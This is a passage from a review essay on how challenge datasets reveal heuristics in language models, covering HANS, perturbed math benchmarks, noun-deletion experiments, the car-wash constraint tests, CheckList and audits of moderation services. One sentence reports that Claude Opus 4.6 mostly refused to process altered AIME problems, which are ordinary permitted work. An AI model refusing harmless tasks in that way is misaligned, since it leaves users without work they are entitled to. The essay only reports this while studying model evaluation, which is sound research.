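All of these results come from models released before 2020. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects to researchers using such results to underclaim, or imply that current systems are much less capable than they are. His main example is a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to each passage in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. In an example that Schlegel and colleagues reproduce, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The model correctly answers John Elway from the original passage, but answers Jeff Dean after a sentence is added saying that Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

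The best system that Jia and Liang studied had an F1 score of 39 out of 100 on these misleading passages, where F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. BERT, from 2018, reached 64, and XLNet, from 2019, reached 69. On the ordinary test, the three scored 81, 87 and 89. The gap between the two tests had halved in two years, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about deep learning in general. Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing pretrained models. None tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT.

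Bowman acknowledges that companies and researchers also exaggerate what models can do, but he worries that underclaiming makes warnings less effective. If a company can see that its system works well, and researchers tell it that such systems don't understand language, it has less reason to believe them when they point out a real harm. His objection applies to the case for abstaining, since BERT's scores on HANS in 2019 are good evidence about BERT but not about a chatbot released in 2026.

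Recent scores on the same datasets are scarce. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that among the papers announcing major large language models, only the one for GPT-3 reported an NLI score. They tested the Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models on HANS and other NLI sets. The models did poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt, but a single worked example helped a lot, and larger models generally did better. The researchers found almost no HANS sentences in the training text of two models they had trained themselves, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the good scores.

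Other template tests on logic have given similar results. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tests models on syllogisms whose logical validity can conflict with the believability of their conclusions. A model that judges arguments by their plausibility will fail this test. Six models scored above 95% on validity, while five scored below 70%, including the small Llama 3.2 1B at 52%.

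*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether language models reject fallacies such as inferring A from "if A, then B" and B. In one set of problems, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rejected only 30% of them, but it rejected 95% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Llama 3.1 8B, also from 2024, rejected 3% without the examples and 2% with them. GPT-4o apparently needed only to see what the task was, but a developer who saw only the scores without examples would have judged both models incapable.

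### Altered mathematics and medical questions

Since 2023, much of this testing has moved to mathematics. GSM8K is a widely used set of school-level word problems. GSM-Symbolic turns some of them into templates to vary the names and numbers, and GSM-Plus alters them in eight ways, including rewording, irrelevant facts and extra steps. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that adding one clause to a GSM-Symbolic problem reduced some models' accuracy by up to 65%. It also cautions against comparing such figures directly with those for newer models, since the prompts differ.

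GPT-4 scored 93% on GSM8K and 86% on GSM-Plus in 2024, according to *Adaptive Multi-Expert Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Routing and Uncertainty-Guided Aggregation* (2026). In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured smaller drops for newer models on both older sets, then made the tests harder by rewriting each problem's story while keeping its numbers and calculation. For instance, a plague that infects people became a rumour that spreads among them. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added spelling mistakes, as in the Stress Test, to GSM8K problems.

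| Model | Alteration to GSM8K | Year of test | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM-Plus | 2024 | −7.7 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | GSM-Symbolic | 2026 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | GSM-Plus | 2026 | −3.8 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | GSM-Plus with a new story | 2026 | −9.1 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal reasoning effort | GSM-Plus with a new story | 2026 | −18.5 |
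| GPT-5.4, standard mode | Swapped letters | 2026 | −15 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking mode | Swapped letters | 2026 | −23 |

Changing only the names and numbers in a problem now makes little difference to accuracy. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) found the same for three open models, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, whose accuracy dropped by between 0.7 and 4.6 points. The larger drops are harder to interpret. Some GSM-Plus alterations add steps to the calculation, so part of the loss may be due to the problems being harder. The test of swapped letters used only 100 problems, so the gap between GPT-5.4's two modes could be partly chance. Even so, a model that solves 97% of clean problems but 82% of misspelled ones has a weakness that real users could run into.

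Differences between models are now often larger than the average effect of an alteration. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the text of problems from the AIME, a demanding American school competition, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell on average by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two smaller models with downloadable weights. Accuracy also fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, but that model had mostly refused to process the altered text. The benchmark scored refusals as wrong answers, although the difference matters when deciding whether a model should abstain.

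Medical questions test a heuristic more directly. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Some cases included an early suggestion with no evidence behind it. In training, 70% of these suggestions were correct. On new cases, the model scored 66% without a suggestion and 37% with a misleading one. The best training method they tried raised the score with a misleading suggestion only to 45%.

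Altering an exam question can also make its marked answer wrong. For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, researchers took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that this was now the right choice, and the final test contained 68 questions. Each question is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so only large differences between models are meaningful.

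The argument for abstaining originally concerned fine-tuned classifiers, which can still fail as badly as they did in 2019. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a multilingual classifier on Urdu news in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. It scored an F1 of 0.93 on new articles from the same collection. On a second collection, which was not designed to fool it and where both kinds averaged at least 160 words, it called 99.7% of the articles fake. Haroon gives its average F1 across the two classes there as 0.005, but this must be an error. Half the articles were fake, so calling nearly all of them fake would give an average F1 of about 0.33. The 0.005 probably refers to the real articles alone, but the classifier was useless on the second collection by either figure.

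### Tests selected by a model's mistakes

Bowman's second objection concerns test sets built from a model's failures. Crowd workers interact with a model and write examples meant to make it fail, and the test set usually contains only the examples the model got wrong. That model therefore scores 0% by design. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of the sentences people write and another on 0.1%. Collecting failures of the second would take much longer, but each model would score 0% on the test set built from its own failures. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Models similar to the one that people tried to fool will also score badly, however capable they are.

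Disagreement between people makes this worse. If a careful annotator sometimes disagrees with the majority, someone could collect just those cases and produce a test on which that annotator scores 0%. This is a realistic worry for NLI. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 supposed errors of Llama 3.1 405B on MNLI and found all of them open to interpretation to some degree. In one case, 31 of 100 annotators had chosen the model's answer.

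ANLI (Adversarial NLI) is the best-known NLI set of this kind. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), which mainly studies the effect of deleting words, reports that on the unaltered pairs GPT-4o scored 71%, Mistral Large 3 64% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 58%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 42% error rate on ANLI should not be taken as its error rate in everyday use. The model also scored only 74% on ordinary MNLI, ten points below the fine-tuned BERT of 2019, and it is hard to believe that it understands English less well than BERT did. Fine-tuning probably taught BERT how MNLI's annotators use the three labels.

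HANS is much less exposed to this objection. McCoy and colleagues chose its templates based on what the heuristics predict, and did not select sentences by whether BERT got them wrong. The linguists scored 97% and the retrained BERT scored 100%, so the construction does not force a low score. BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects is therefore informative. The average over all the templates is less informative because it depends on which constructions McCoy and colleagues included. Bowman's point about outdated models applies to HANS as much as to any other test.

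Other challenge datasets fall in between. Naik and colleagues chose the Stress Test's categories from one model's errors, but they did not filter its sentences by a model's answers. Of the six models tested, the one whose errors they used scored highest on ordinary MNLI and lowest on numbers, word overlap, negation and spelling. The model's design may partly explain this, but so may the choice of categories.

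Singh and colleagues used three other models to filter their rewritten problems, and discarded many of those on which all three agreed, because such problems might be too easy. With a moderate filter, rewriting the GSM-Plus problems lowered accuracy by roughly 9% to 19% relative to GSM8K, depending on the model. With the strictest filter, the same models' accuracy dropped by an average of about 28% on the combined alterations.

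### What a score can show

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", and they extend the point to challenge datasets generally. A low score on sound items shows that a model does not reliably apply the right rule to them, but a high score can't show that it does, since no test covers every nearby case. For example, BERT scored 100% on HANS after retraining, but when one type of passive was left out of its training, it again failed completely on that type.

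A score is better evidence that a model uses a particular heuristic when the test includes matched items on which that heuristic succeeds. BERT's results were near-perfect on one half of HANS, so general confusion is unlikely to explain its failures on the other half. The number test is weaker evidence of a missing skill, because relying on word overlap could have produced most of the same errors. A low score can also mean that the model misinterpreted what the tester wanted, as GPT-4o's improvement from 30% to 95% suggests.

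Confidence is the most important omission from these scores for deciding when to abstain. Two models could both score 4% on the same pairs, one with 51% confidence in its wrong answers and the other with 99%. A selector could withhold most of the first model's errors but almost none of the second's.

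## Experiments that separate heuristics from missing skills

Researchers cannot tell from a challenge dataset score alone why a model failed or how it succeeded. They have tried to narrow down the causes by changing one thing and checking whether the model's answers change. They have retrained models on a few challenge examples, deleted words that a reader would need to answer, and edited the fact that determines the right answer.

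### Retraining on a few challenge examples

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, start with a model trained on an ordinary dataset and measure its accuracy on an ordinary test and a challenge test. They then continue the training on a small sample of challenge examples and measure both accuracies again. They call this inoculation, because the model receives a small dose of what harms it. (The later term "inoculation prompting", from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), means something else: deliberately eliciting an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows it less afterwards.)

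Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

1. The model catches up on the challenge test and keeps its ordinary accuracy. The original training data probably lacked such examples, and the model could learn from them once it had some.
2. Neither accuracy changes. The weakness then seems to lie in the type of model, which cannot adapt even with some exposure.
3. Ordinary accuracy falls, whatever happens on the challenge test. The two datasets then reward different behaviour, for example because a word that goes with one label in the first goes with another in the second.

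"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" further trained two pre-BERT models, ESIM and decomposable attention, on small numbers of examples from five of the Stress Test's categories. On the word overlap and negation tests, 100 examples were enough to close over 90% of the gap between ESIM's ordinary and challenge accuracy, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. On the spelling and length tests, even 1,000 examples hardly helped. A version of ESIM that also read words letter by letter did no better on misspellings, so the problem was not only that the model had never seen the misspelled words. The length result is less informative, because ESIM had lost only about 2.5 points on that test before the extra training.

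The first outcome is weaker evidence of a skill than it looks, because a model can pass the negation test just by learning to ignore the phrase "and false is not true". Naik and colleagues tried training on "green is not red" instead and did not get the same benefit, which suggests that models learn to ignore particular phrases.

The number test shows the problem more clearly. ESIM caught up completely after 100 examples and decomposable attention after 750. In their discussion, Liu and colleagues put the number needed as low as 50, and they doubt that any model could learn arithmetic from so few. They found that three rules label 82% of the test's 7,596 pairs correctly:

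- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction. This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
- If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer neutral. This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
- If the premise contains one of them, answer entailment. This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 pairs.

None of these rules compares two numbers. The second gives the wrong answer for Tim's cement, because "less than 750 pounds" is in the hypothesis and the hypothesis follows from the premise. Both models also became substantially less accurate on ordinary pairs. The first rule may help explain that loss, since most ordinary pairs contain neither phrase and a model that followed the rule strictly would call every such pair a contradiction.

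Jia and Liang's misleading passages gave a similar result. After training on 400 examples, a reading comprehension model called BiDAF recovered more than 60% of the performance it had lost, but its performance on ordinary passages fell by 7%. The misleading sentence always comes last in these passages, so the model could improve by ignoring the last sentence. Liu and colleagues left out the antonym test because a model retrained on it would only have learned to answer "contradiction" every time.

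### Varying the retraining data

A stricter test is to retrain a model on one version of a problem and test it on another. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) did this with BERT in *Diversify Your Datasets*, using two kinds of inference. One was the dative alternation, the relation between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The other was comparing numbers, as in "more than 7 years" and "more than 2 years". They turned MNLI sentences into templates and had crowd workers write phrases for the gaps, producing hundreds of premises per template. This let them control how the training and test examples differed.

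Before retraining, BERT scored 51% on the dative pairs and 40% on the number pairs. With 4,000 dative examples, its accuracy on contradictions rose from nearly 0% to 90%. BERT needed about 10,000 examples for the number pairs but seemed to master them too, though its accuracy on MNLI fell by up to 6.5%. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, these results would mean that MNLI simply lacked such examples.

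Rozen and colleagues then retrained BERT using only numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new sentences with numbers in that range, but stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 training examples. The training range contains 20 numbers and therefore 400 ordered pairs, so each pair would appear about 50 times in 20,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues suggest that BERT had mostly memorised which number in a pair was larger, and conclude that the weakness lies in the model after all.

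By Geiger and colleagues' standard of fairness, that conclusion depends on the structure the learner starts with. The numbers from 30 to 49 include every comparison of final digits, such as 36 with 37, so a learner that compared digits the same way in each position could have handled 60 and 70. BERT either lacked that structure or did not apply it here.

On the dative pairs, by contrast, BERT did well with verbs it had not seen in retraining, but it did worse on long, complex sentences when retrained on short, simple ones than when retrained on complex ones. Sentence complexity made little difference for numbers. A developer who wants to repair a failure therefore needs to know which kind of variety the retraining data needs, and a single test set drawn from the same templates as that data will not show this.

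### Deleting the nouns

Aarne Talman and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis took the opposite approach in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, published in November 2026. They removed information that a person would need and measured how much accuracy remained. Without its nouns, the pair about the actor and the judge becomes "The was paid by the" and "The paid the". A model that still labels such pairs correctly must be using something other than who paid whom.

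They measure what survives as a share of above-chance performance:

*R* = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before deletion − chance)

An *R* of 100 means deletion did not lower accuracy, and 0 means accuracy fell to chance. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 87.8% on intact pairs and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so *R* is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72.

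Deletion also pushes large language models towards a single answer, which complicates the results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 52% of intact MNLI pairs and to 87% of pairs without nouns. Where the models' answer scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score over all pairs before choosing the highest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps 49% of its above-chance performance with this correction and 22% without it.

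The experiments covered eight language models and fine-tuned classifiers. Every system that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on the adversarially written ANLI. Model size made little difference, as the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, a model with public training data, kept 68% and 70% on MNLI.

### Memorisation or cues

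The figures may be higher on MNLI because the models saw the dataset during pretraining and recognised the damaged pairs. Alternatively, MNLI may contain cues that survive the deletion, such as "not" or "never" in the hypothesis, which often occur with contradiction.

To check for memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. The model succeeded about as often on ANLI as on MNLI. They also searched OLMo's pretraining text for 13-word runs from the two datasets. The text contained 21% of the MNLI premises, but 72% and 71% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia. If familiarity protected a model from the deletion, performance should have dropped less on ANLI than on MNLI, but it dropped much more.

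Within each dataset, premises that occurred in the pretraining text were compared with premises that did not. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a difference at the usual 95% level, where chance alone would produce about 4, and the differences went in both directions. The search for matching premises would miss paraphrased copies, and it covered the training text of an earlier OLMo version. The training data of most of the other models are not public. The results are therefore good evidence against memorisation as the main cause, but they cannot exclude it for every model.

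To test for cues, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the words of the hypothesis alone. It labelled 54% of MNLI correctly. When they deleted the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the items the classifier got right than on the others. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not", it lost more on the items the classifier got right. The smaller OLMo and Qwen3.8-27B behaved the same way, but the four models queried through a cloud service did not. GPT-4o lost 9 points more on the items the classifier got right.

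The best evidence comes from 368 new items. The premises are sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, when all the models had already been trained, so memorisation cannot explain the results. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, either in the style of MNLI or under instructions to avoid its known cues, and 14 volunteers checked the labels. A small set of naturally occurring pairs makes up the rest. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on those written to avoid the cues (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, the order reversed in all seven models tested that way. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because most items had a single annotator and the hypotheses written to avoid cues were longer.

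Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, was a partial exception. It kept 43% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, so the large difference between the datasets almost disappeared. These figures come from 400 items per dataset and are not corrected for a favourite answer. Like the other models, Grok 4.7 did better on the new items with cues than without them. Reasoning may reduce reliance on cues, but one model is not enough to establish that.

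These results show that cues are enough to answer much of MNLI, but not that a model uses them when the nouns are present, because a model that can understand the full text may also guess well from part of it. Every model scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free items, so the models can draw these inferences without the known cues.

Prior knowledge can also help models perform above chance when the evidence is missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the passages containing the evidence from yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical test. The models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, probably because they already knew the biology. Answering a medical question from knowledge is not a superficial heuristic, but it would be a fault if the task were to report what a particular document contains.

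Smaller edits that preserve the meaning can give more direct evidence of what a model uses. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) changed the words that most influenced fine-tuned classifiers, for example from "boring" to "plain". They found that the models relied too heavily on names and formatting.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich's test for the company Opper, reports that 42 of the models answered "walk" on the first attempt, and only five answered "drive" in all of ten further attempts. Sonar Pro answered "drive" four times out of ten, but its stated reason was that walking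 burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than the drive.

A model can answer correctly without using the reasoning a question is meant to test. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash might choose driving because the car must be there, or because it tends to choose driving whatever the errand. To distinguish these explanations, they change the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, which doesn't require the car. Only a model that takes account of whether the car is needed will then change its answer.

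Let *a* be the probability that a model chooses driving when the hidden constraint applies, and *r* the probability that it still does so when the constraint is gone. The model misses the constraint with probability 1 − *a* and over-applies it with probability *r*. A test that contains only questions with the constraint reports an accuracy of *a*. If the test gives equal weight to both versions, accuracy is the average of *a* and 1 − *r*. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives:

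*a* − (*a* + 1 − *r*)/2 = (*r* − (1 − *a*))/2

The one-sided test overstates paired accuracy by half the difference between the rate at which a model over-applies the constraint and the rate at which it misses it. If a model makes both errors equally often, the two accuracies are equal. A model that always chooses driving scores 100% on the one-sided test and 50% on the pairs.

For GPT-5.4, on a set of 100 such pairs, *a* is 0.916 and *r* is 0.306. Paired accuracy is (0.916 + 0.694)/2, or 0.805, so the one-sided test overstates it by 0.111.

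### HOB and CORE-100

Li and colleagues built two datasets around this idea. One of them, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts covering five kinds of hidden constraint. An object may have to be present, as the car must be at the car wash. The means may be inadequate for the job, a precondition may fail, a business may not offer the service, or a required step or opening time may rule the option out. On the prompts where a constraint applies, 14 models averaged 84%, but only 61.5% when the constraint was an object's presence. On matched questions, accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the distracting cue, such as distance, became weaker.

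HOB is less suitable for measuring whether answers depend on the constraint, because its two versions of a question often differ in many words. Li and colleagues audited 100 of these pairs and found that only four were close enough. For CORE-100, they wrote 100 new pairs in which one small edit reverses the right choice, such as replacing a couch with a lamp in a question about carrying something home. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters agreed on the action in each version. They finalized each batch of scenarios before testing any model on it.

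| | Chose the constrained option when it was needed | Chose it when it was not needed | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 90.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 93.3% |

All ten models tested over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so a test with only cases where the constraint applies would have overstated every model's accuracy. It would also have ranked the models incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate when the constraint applied but ranked fourth on the pairs.

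The human figures are probably too high, because the same ratings determined which scenarios entered the dataset. Wunderlich reports that when a survey company put the original question to 10,000 people, only 71.5% chose driving. These people had no training and chose between two buttons, while the CORE-100 raters were trained volunteers judging carefully selected questions. A reasonable human standard for everyday advice may lie between the two figures.

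Questions about whether an object was present were again the hardest. On the 16 such scenarios in CORE-100, GPT-5.4 chose the constrained option only 47% of the time when it was needed, but it made no such errors on the other kinds of scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made none of these errors on the 16, so not all models fail this way any more.

Li and colleagues also added a clause that stated the problem outright, such as that the couch was far too heavy to carry. For comparison, they added an irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of its cover. Stating the problem raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant clause did, and GPT-5.4's by 7 points more. These models could often apply a constraint once it was in the text, so part of their difficulty was recognising it when it was unstated.

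Prompts that tell a model to look for constraints had less effect. One such prompt told models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. It raised the share of HOB prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten samples from 66% to 75%. On CORE-100, it barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when the constraint applied, and it made the model over-apply constraints 5 points more often. Only one of the twelve planned combinations of prompt and model gave a statistically reliable improvement on the pairs, of about 4 points in the difference between *a* and *r*.

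Automated grading can introduce the same error. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a grader and included the original constraint in its instructions. In the versions where that constraint no longer applied, the grader marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong.

### Varying the distance

Li and colleagues used seven models whose weights are public, so they could read off probabilities instead of counting answers. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and computed the log odds of walking against driving at each distance, with positive values favouring walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

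If the need for the car determined the answer, the car wash values would be negative at every distance. In six of the seven models, they started positive and fell with distance, much as they did for coffee, and the models switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car lowered the values at every distance, but distance still influenced the answer.

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash, so the need for the car shifted it by 3.5 towards driving, but it still chose walking. GPT-OSS-120B shifted by a similar amount, from +0.9 to −2.1, and chose driving because it had hardly favoured walking for coffee. In Wunderlich's test, which used different wording and asked for reasons, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving only once in ten attempts, which suggests that its correct answers here were fragile.

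Li and colleagues emphasise that the two curves correlate at 0.80 or more in every model. That is fairly weak evidence, since any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate. The switching points are better evidence, because a person who understood the errand would have none. The models also had to answer immediately, so the curves may not describe a model that reasons first.

The curves also show how confident the models were, which most challenge scores leave out. On the original question at 100 metres, the six failing models had average values between +2.2 and +13.8. A value of +2.2 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability for walking if those are the only two answers. On a typical wording of the question, a selector with an 80% confidence threshold would therefore accept the wrong answer even from the least confident of these models.

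### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

In all three designs, both the relevant information and something else affect the models' answers, and accuracy on a single fixed test cannot separate the two influences. The designs show less about what happens inside the model. A model that answers "walk" may lack the knowledge that the car must be at the car wash, or may have it and not use it.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish heuristics from missing skills. They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the impossible part with numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined in 55% of cases. Some responses mentioned the problem but carried out the request anyway. For four models, the researchers followed up on these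 responses by asking about the underlying fact without the task. More than 90% of the new answers were correct, and the researchers conclude that the models had the knowledge but the task suppressed it.

That conclusion is too broad. The retest covered only responses that had already mentioned the problem, so some relevant knowledge was to be expected. For DeepSeek-R1, those were 16% of all responses, while another 60% gave no sign that anything was wrong. Wu and colleagues did not retest this larger group, where missing knowledge would be most likely. They also found that telling models to check feasibility helped a great deal, but they had no matching set of feasible requests. The CORE-100 results show why one is necessary, because such a prompt could also make a model object to feasible tasks.

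*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* offers a cleaner case of unused knowledge.

In that 2026 paper's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in 100 out of 100 attempts when given a short prompt that structured its reasoning, and each time it mentioned that the car had to be there. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, it was right in 0% to 30% of attempts. The model could evidently produce the relevant fact, but whether it did depended on the rest of the prompt.

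If retraining on 100 examples repairs a failure, the examples may have taught the model something new or only drawn out an ability it already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to separate teaching from eliciting. Neither description fits well for BERT retrained to compare numbers from 30 to 49, because it could not compare numbers outside that range. It had learned the answers to a few hundred comparisons, and a test limited to those numbers would have made it appear to have the general skill.

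## Evidence from deployed systems

The argument for abstaining depends on the assumption that the failures exposed by challenge datasets also endanger deployed systems. Arora and colleagues cite CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, as their evidence for this.

### CheckList

CheckList gives testers a list of abilities that most language tasks need, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. For each ability, they write up to three types of test:

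- A minimum functionality test is a set of short, simple sentences with known answers. "I like this seat", for example, is favourable.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as a place name, and checks that the prediction stays the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more favourable.

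Invariance and directional tests need no labelled data, because they only compare a model's predictions before and after a change to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore run them on real tweets to airlines. They queried the paid sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested a RoBERTa model they had fine-tuned on film reviews.

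| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.2% |
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| Place name replaced in a real tweet | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped in a real tweet | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |

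The figures are failure rates, and each quoted sentence represents a set built on the same pattern. In the last two rows, a failure means the prediction changed, whether or not the original prediction was right.

RoBERTa handled most sentences with the first pattern, so the services' failures on it were avoidable. BERT, fine-tuned on the same film reviews, failed on 84.8% of these sentences. But it was 91.5% accurate on ordinary review sentences containing a negation, which made up 18% of the validation set, and 92.7% accurate overall. If BERT fails as often on natural sentences with this pattern as on the constructed ones, its error rate implies that they make up at most roughly a tenth of the negated sentences, or one review sentence in 55. The pattern may be more or less common in tweets to airlines.

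Ribeiro and colleagues then spent about five hours with the team responsible for Microsoft's service. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and its own test sets, including one for negation, and added new examples when customers reported bugs. In the session, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. Some covered hashtags such as "#IHateYou" or implied criticism such as "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it had not known about and planned to fix them.

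Customers had not reported these bugs, perhaps because they rarely sent such sentences or did not notice the errors. A company that runs thousands of tweets through a sentiment service probably looks at the average and checks few individual labels.

In a separate user study, 18 people spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those given CheckList's list of abilities found 5.5, and those also given templates for generating sentences found 6.2. This is good evidence that CheckList helps people find bugs, but the participants were looking for them, so the study does not show how many of these bugs ordinary users would encounter.

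CheckList shows that commercial products made basic errors. It does not report that anyone was harmed, and it is even weaker evidence about out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues did not have the services' training data, and nothing shows that the test sentences were OOD for the services. A passenger could easily write, for example, that a flight was better than expected. If such sentences were in-distribution, even a perfect OOD detector would not flag them.

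More is known about the two research models, which were fine-tuned on film reviews. Sentences about planes are OOD for them, at least in topic, yet BERT made no errors on simple ones such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary", and RoBERTa failed on only 0.2% of them. The change of topic alone caused few errors, so BERT's failures on the negated sentences probably came from how those sentences were constructed.

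### Moderation services

Content moderation provides better evidence about systems in use, because some people have long experience of its mistakes. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) started from a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. One interviewee said that when people quote a hateful post to condemn it, the system flags them too.

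HateCheck addresses such concerns with 29 tests containing 3,728 short examples. Many harmless examples differ only slightly from hateful ones. Röttger and colleagues ran the tests on two commercial services, Perspective (from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw) and SiftNinja (from Two Hat).

Perspective recognised 89.5% of the hateful examples but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It correctly classified 3.8% of sentences that negated a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and 15.6% of those that quoted hate to condemn it. It accepted only 28.4% of reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. These errors suggest that Perspective flagged hateful phrases without taking account of the words around them. SiftNinja accepted 86.6% of the harmless examples but caught only 9.0% of the hateful ones.

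Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services between March and August 2024 in *Lost in Moderation*. The services still flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, and they often relied on words for groups, such as "black". Google's service labelled 385 of the 400 sentences in a test set about Jewish people as toxic. Only 200 of them were, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless sentences.

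Some of the errors depend on where the threshold is set. On a partly machine-generated set of indirect hate speech, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others. Its AUROC was 83%, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful sentences but raised more false alarms. A website that uses the service chooses its own threshold, so its error rate may differ considerably from the audit's.

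Both studies tested deployed products on sentences that researchers had written or collected. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to actual traffic by using a random sample of 240,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Three annotators labelled each tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful. Tonneau and colleagues ran Perspective and several publicly available models on the sample.

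The models' mean average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic hate speech datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Average precision summarises what share of the flagged texts are hateful as the threshold varies. This comparison exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because a random ranking scores about the same as the share of hateful texts in the set, which is 69% for the English version of HateCheck and 0.7% for the tweets. The low score still matters to a moderator, because no model in any language or country found half of the hateful tweets while keeping at least half of its flags correct.

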